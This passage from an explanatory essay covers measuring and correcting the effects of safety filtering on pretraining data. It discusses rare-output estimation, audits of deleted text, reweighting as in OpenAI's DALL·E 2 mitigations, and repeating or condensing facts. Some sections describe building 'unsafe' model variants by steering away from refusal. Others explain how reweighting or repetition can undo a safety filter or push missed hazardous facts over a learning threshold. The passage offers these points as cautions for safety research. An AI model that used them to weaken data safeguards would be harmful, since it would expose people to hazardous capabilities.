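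Estimating a recipe's failure rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, and ranking two recipes by one model each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the true difference would have to be about 14 points for developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With three pretraining runs per recipe, 8 points would be enough.

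These failures were common, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rate of a rare failure varies from run to run. Suppose it typically varies by 30%. A doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would then be only 1.5 times the standard error of the difference between two runs, even with unlimited responses. Developers would need at least four runs of each recipe to detect the doubling reliably.

General benchmark scores vary much less between runs, which can give developers false confidence in a single run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on general tasks for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five small model sizes. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across runs, but agreement on individual answers was only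 about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models with the same score can therefore answer many questions differently.

### Estimating rare behavior from fewer responses

Several methods reduce the number of responses developers need. One is importance sampling, which draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. Each harmful response counts in proportion to

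probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of it, which they made by steering the model's internal activity away from refusal. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and each of those answers is 200 times as likely as under the original model, the original rate is 0.02/200, or 1 in 10,000. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt from about 500 samples.

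In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's parameters instead and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one set of harmless test events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as a particular token appearing in the output, their method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But with 128 samples per estimate, the estimates could typically be off by as much as a factor of about 16.

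*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It pauses the model partway through many responses, copies the partial responses that seem to be heading toward the rare event, and drops some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate stays correct on average.

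Another approach is to use the most dangerous prompts in a small test to forecast the most dangerous ones in a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a given harmful output, then fitted a line to the ten highest values after rescaling them. The line implies that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst prompt in a hundred produces the harmful output with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand with probability 10⁻⁴, so that the exponent shrinks by a third. If the pattern holds, the probability is 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) for the worst in 100,000.

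Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, and the test and deployment prompts came from the same source.

A tenfold error is acceptable when deciding whether a behavior will ever appear in deployment, but it would hide a doubling caused by a deletion step. Importance sampling is better suited to comparing two models. But if deleting text changes how a model represents harm, as the 4chan experiments suggest, the unsafe version may match one model well and the other poorly. No sampling method reduces the variation between training runs.

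### Auditing the deleted text

Developers can measure what a deletion step did to the data far more cheaply than what it did to the model. An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Save the deleted documents as well as the kept ones.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Have people label the samples without knowing which group a document came from.
4. Scale the counts up to the whole corpus.
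5. Divide each content type's keep rate k by the corpus average K to get its change in share.

A sample of a few thousand documents would contain very few examples of content that makes up one document in 2,000, so auditors first need a loose classifier to find candidates. In an example with invented numbers for moral edge cases, a filter keeps 20 million of 100 million documents, so K is 20%. The auditors label 1,000 candidates from each group.

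| | Kept | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20 million | 80 million |
| Candidates from the classifier | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Genuine among 1,000 labeled candidates | 300 | 440 |
| Estimated edge cases | 6,000 | 44,000 |

The keep rate is 6,000/50,000, or 12%, so the share changed by a factor of 12%/20%, or 0.6. Moral edge cases fell from one document in 2,000 to about one in 3,300. With the 95% margin of error from labeling only 1,000 candidates per group, the share changed by a factor of between about 0.54 and 0.66.

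The documents that the classifier missed are a bigger problem. If the auditors also read 10,000 non-candidates from each group and find no edge cases, the rule of three says that up to 3 in 10,000 non-candidates could still be edge cases. That is about 6,000 documents in the kept group and 24,000 in the deleted group. The true keep rate could then be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and the filter might not have reduced the share at all. If they read 100,000 non-candidates from each group and still find none, the range narrows to 11.5–13%. People could hardly read that many, so a language model would have to do most of the labeling, with people checking its work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which calculates sample sizes for similar audits of AI transcripts, warns that the usual formula for margins of error can make them too narrow when the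 rate is very low.

Auditors should also count tokens, since a filter that keeps short threads and deletes long ones removes a larger share of the text than of the documents. They should redo the calculation on the final mixture, after developers have decided which sources to repeat.

### Why small trial models can mislead

An audit measures how much a kind of content gained or lost, but not whether the change will affect a model. Developers usually test for that by training small trial models on each version of the data, which works badly when models learn content only above a threshold frequency. Under the threshold law of Gu and colleagues, if a trial model learns facts that make up at least one token in a million, a model 100 times as large would learn them at about one in 200 million. The table shows what happens when a filter makes three facts ten times rarer.

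| Frequency before | Frequency after | Small trial model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million | Loses the fact | Still learns it |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | Learns it in neither case | Still learns it |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | Learns it in neither case | Loses the fact |

The trial gives a false alarm for the first fact and misses the loss of the third. Its result for the second is correct only because the trial model can't learn that fact from either corpus. Using a smoother measure than accuracy doesn't solve this, because Gu and colleagues found the same jumps in prediction error. Developers could instead plant harmless invented facts in the training data at several frequencies, find the frequency at which models of a few sizes start to learn them, and extrapolate to larger models, though nobody has tested this up to the size of frontier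 models.

Small trials can also mislead about overall quality. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared an open web corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original looked better at one common learning rate (the size of each training update), but the stricter version looked better at a slightly higher one. With a very small learning rate, the trials ranked 23 datasets in nearly the same order as larger, fully tuned models did. However, the rankings were based on average prediction error, and a model that barely updates is unlikely to memorize rare facts. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), by contrast, argues that data influences small and large models in consistent ways. Even if that is true on average, a particular rare fact may appear often enough for one model to learn it but not the other.

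### Restoring the balance with weights

If an audit shows that a filter removed too many examples from one group, developers can weight each remaining example in that group by K/k during training. In the example above, each remaining edge case would count 1.67 times, which returns the group to its original share.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes using classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator. OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, but most of the images they removed, about 5% of the dataset, were false alarms.

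OpenAI then noticed that, when asked for "a ceo", a test model trained on filtered data drew almost only men, while the model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women. To investigate, OpenAI counted words in the image captions before and after filtering, which is a crude but very fast audit. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also have been biased.

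To calculate the weights, the company trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight was

probability of unfiltered / probability of filtered

An image that the classifier rated 80% likely to come from the unfiltered set would count four times. The company deliberately kept the classifier weak so that it would recognize only broad categories, such as pictures of women, and raise the weight of the whole category. A perfect classifier would have learned the filter's exact rule and given every surviving image the same weight, because all of them had passed the filter.

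Weighting reduced the change in the frequencies of both words to about 1%, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples of bias the company had found. Weighting did not remove the bias already in the original data. An average may also reveal little about specific outputs, since the ratio of "woman" to "man" had shifted by only about 9% while the pictures of chief executives changed dramatically.

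Weighting can't restore a category that a filter deleted entirely, because no examples remain to weight. It also can't restore lost variety within a category. If a filter removes every thread about sexual abuse but keeps milder family disputes, weighting "moral edge cases" more heavily only increases the influence of the family disputes.

Weighting can also undo part of a safety filter. The filter described earlier missed 5% of the dangerous documents, or 500, and deleted half of the harmless biology. Doubling the weight of all surviving biology restores the harmless part, but the model also trains on the 500 missed documents twice as often. If developers applied the same rule to dangerous documents as a separate category, each of those 500 would count twenty times, and the filter would have almost no effect. A classifier like OpenAI's could give the missed documents extra weight even if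 developers didn't intend it, because the documents a filter narrowly misses look most like the ones it removed.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by changing the filter. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for particular kinds of image, partly to reduce the bias against women. Looser filters let more borderline images through. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked White, young and female, so OpenAI also adjusted users' prompts.

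### Repeating and condensing chosen text

Giving an example double weight has much the same effect as showing it twice. Developers can therefore repeat text they consider valuable, such as good moral arguments or refusals with reasons, until it exceeds its original share of the data. They can also set quotas for each class or add new text that shows good behavior.

Repetition brings back some of the memorization and wasted computing that deduplication reduces, and memorized advice threads could expose personal details. It can also make a model less safe, because a document may contain more than the part the developers want. If someone further down the locksmith's thread explains how to get into the flat, repeating the thread teaches the model both replies.

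To help a model learn rare facts without increasing their total share of the training text, Gu and colleagues removed some of the facts at random so that the rest appeared more often. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million invented biographies, even when they made up 30% of its training text. It learned far more when there were fewer biographies and their share was small enough to preserve its general ability.

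| Biographies kept | Details recalled, out of the full set |
|---|---|
| 25% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 62.5% | near zero |

A model learns the most when developers keep just fewer facts than the number at which learning collapses. If they keep slightly too many, the model learns almost none of them. The model will also never learn the facts they discard. Keeping only half of a set of real Wikipedia biographies let a model learn about four times as many facts overall.

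The other method adds short restatements. The team reduced each Wikipedia biography to a single line with the person's name, birth date and occupation, and mixed these lines with the originals, keeping the total share of biographies at 10%. The model learned four times as many facts as without the added lines when their total length was 10% of that of the original biographies, and twenty times as many when it was 30%. This method suits facts that fit on one line, but shortening a moral edge case can remove details that affect people's judgment. For example, "carer lies to woman with dementia, acceptable" omits the woman's lucid mornings, which changed people's minds.

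Both methods would work at least as well for dangerous facts. Suppose a filter misses half of the hazardous documents on a subject, and developers repeat what remains to keep the subject at a fixed share of the mixture. As in the first method, each surviving fact then appears twice as often, so a model that would have learned none of them might now learn many. The second method resembles the common practice of rewriting technical text as lists or questions and answers, which could also lift obscure hazardous details over the threshold. Both risks are inferences from the biography experiments. Developers could reduce them by lowering a subject's share after filtering it and by rerunning the safety filter on any text they rewrite.
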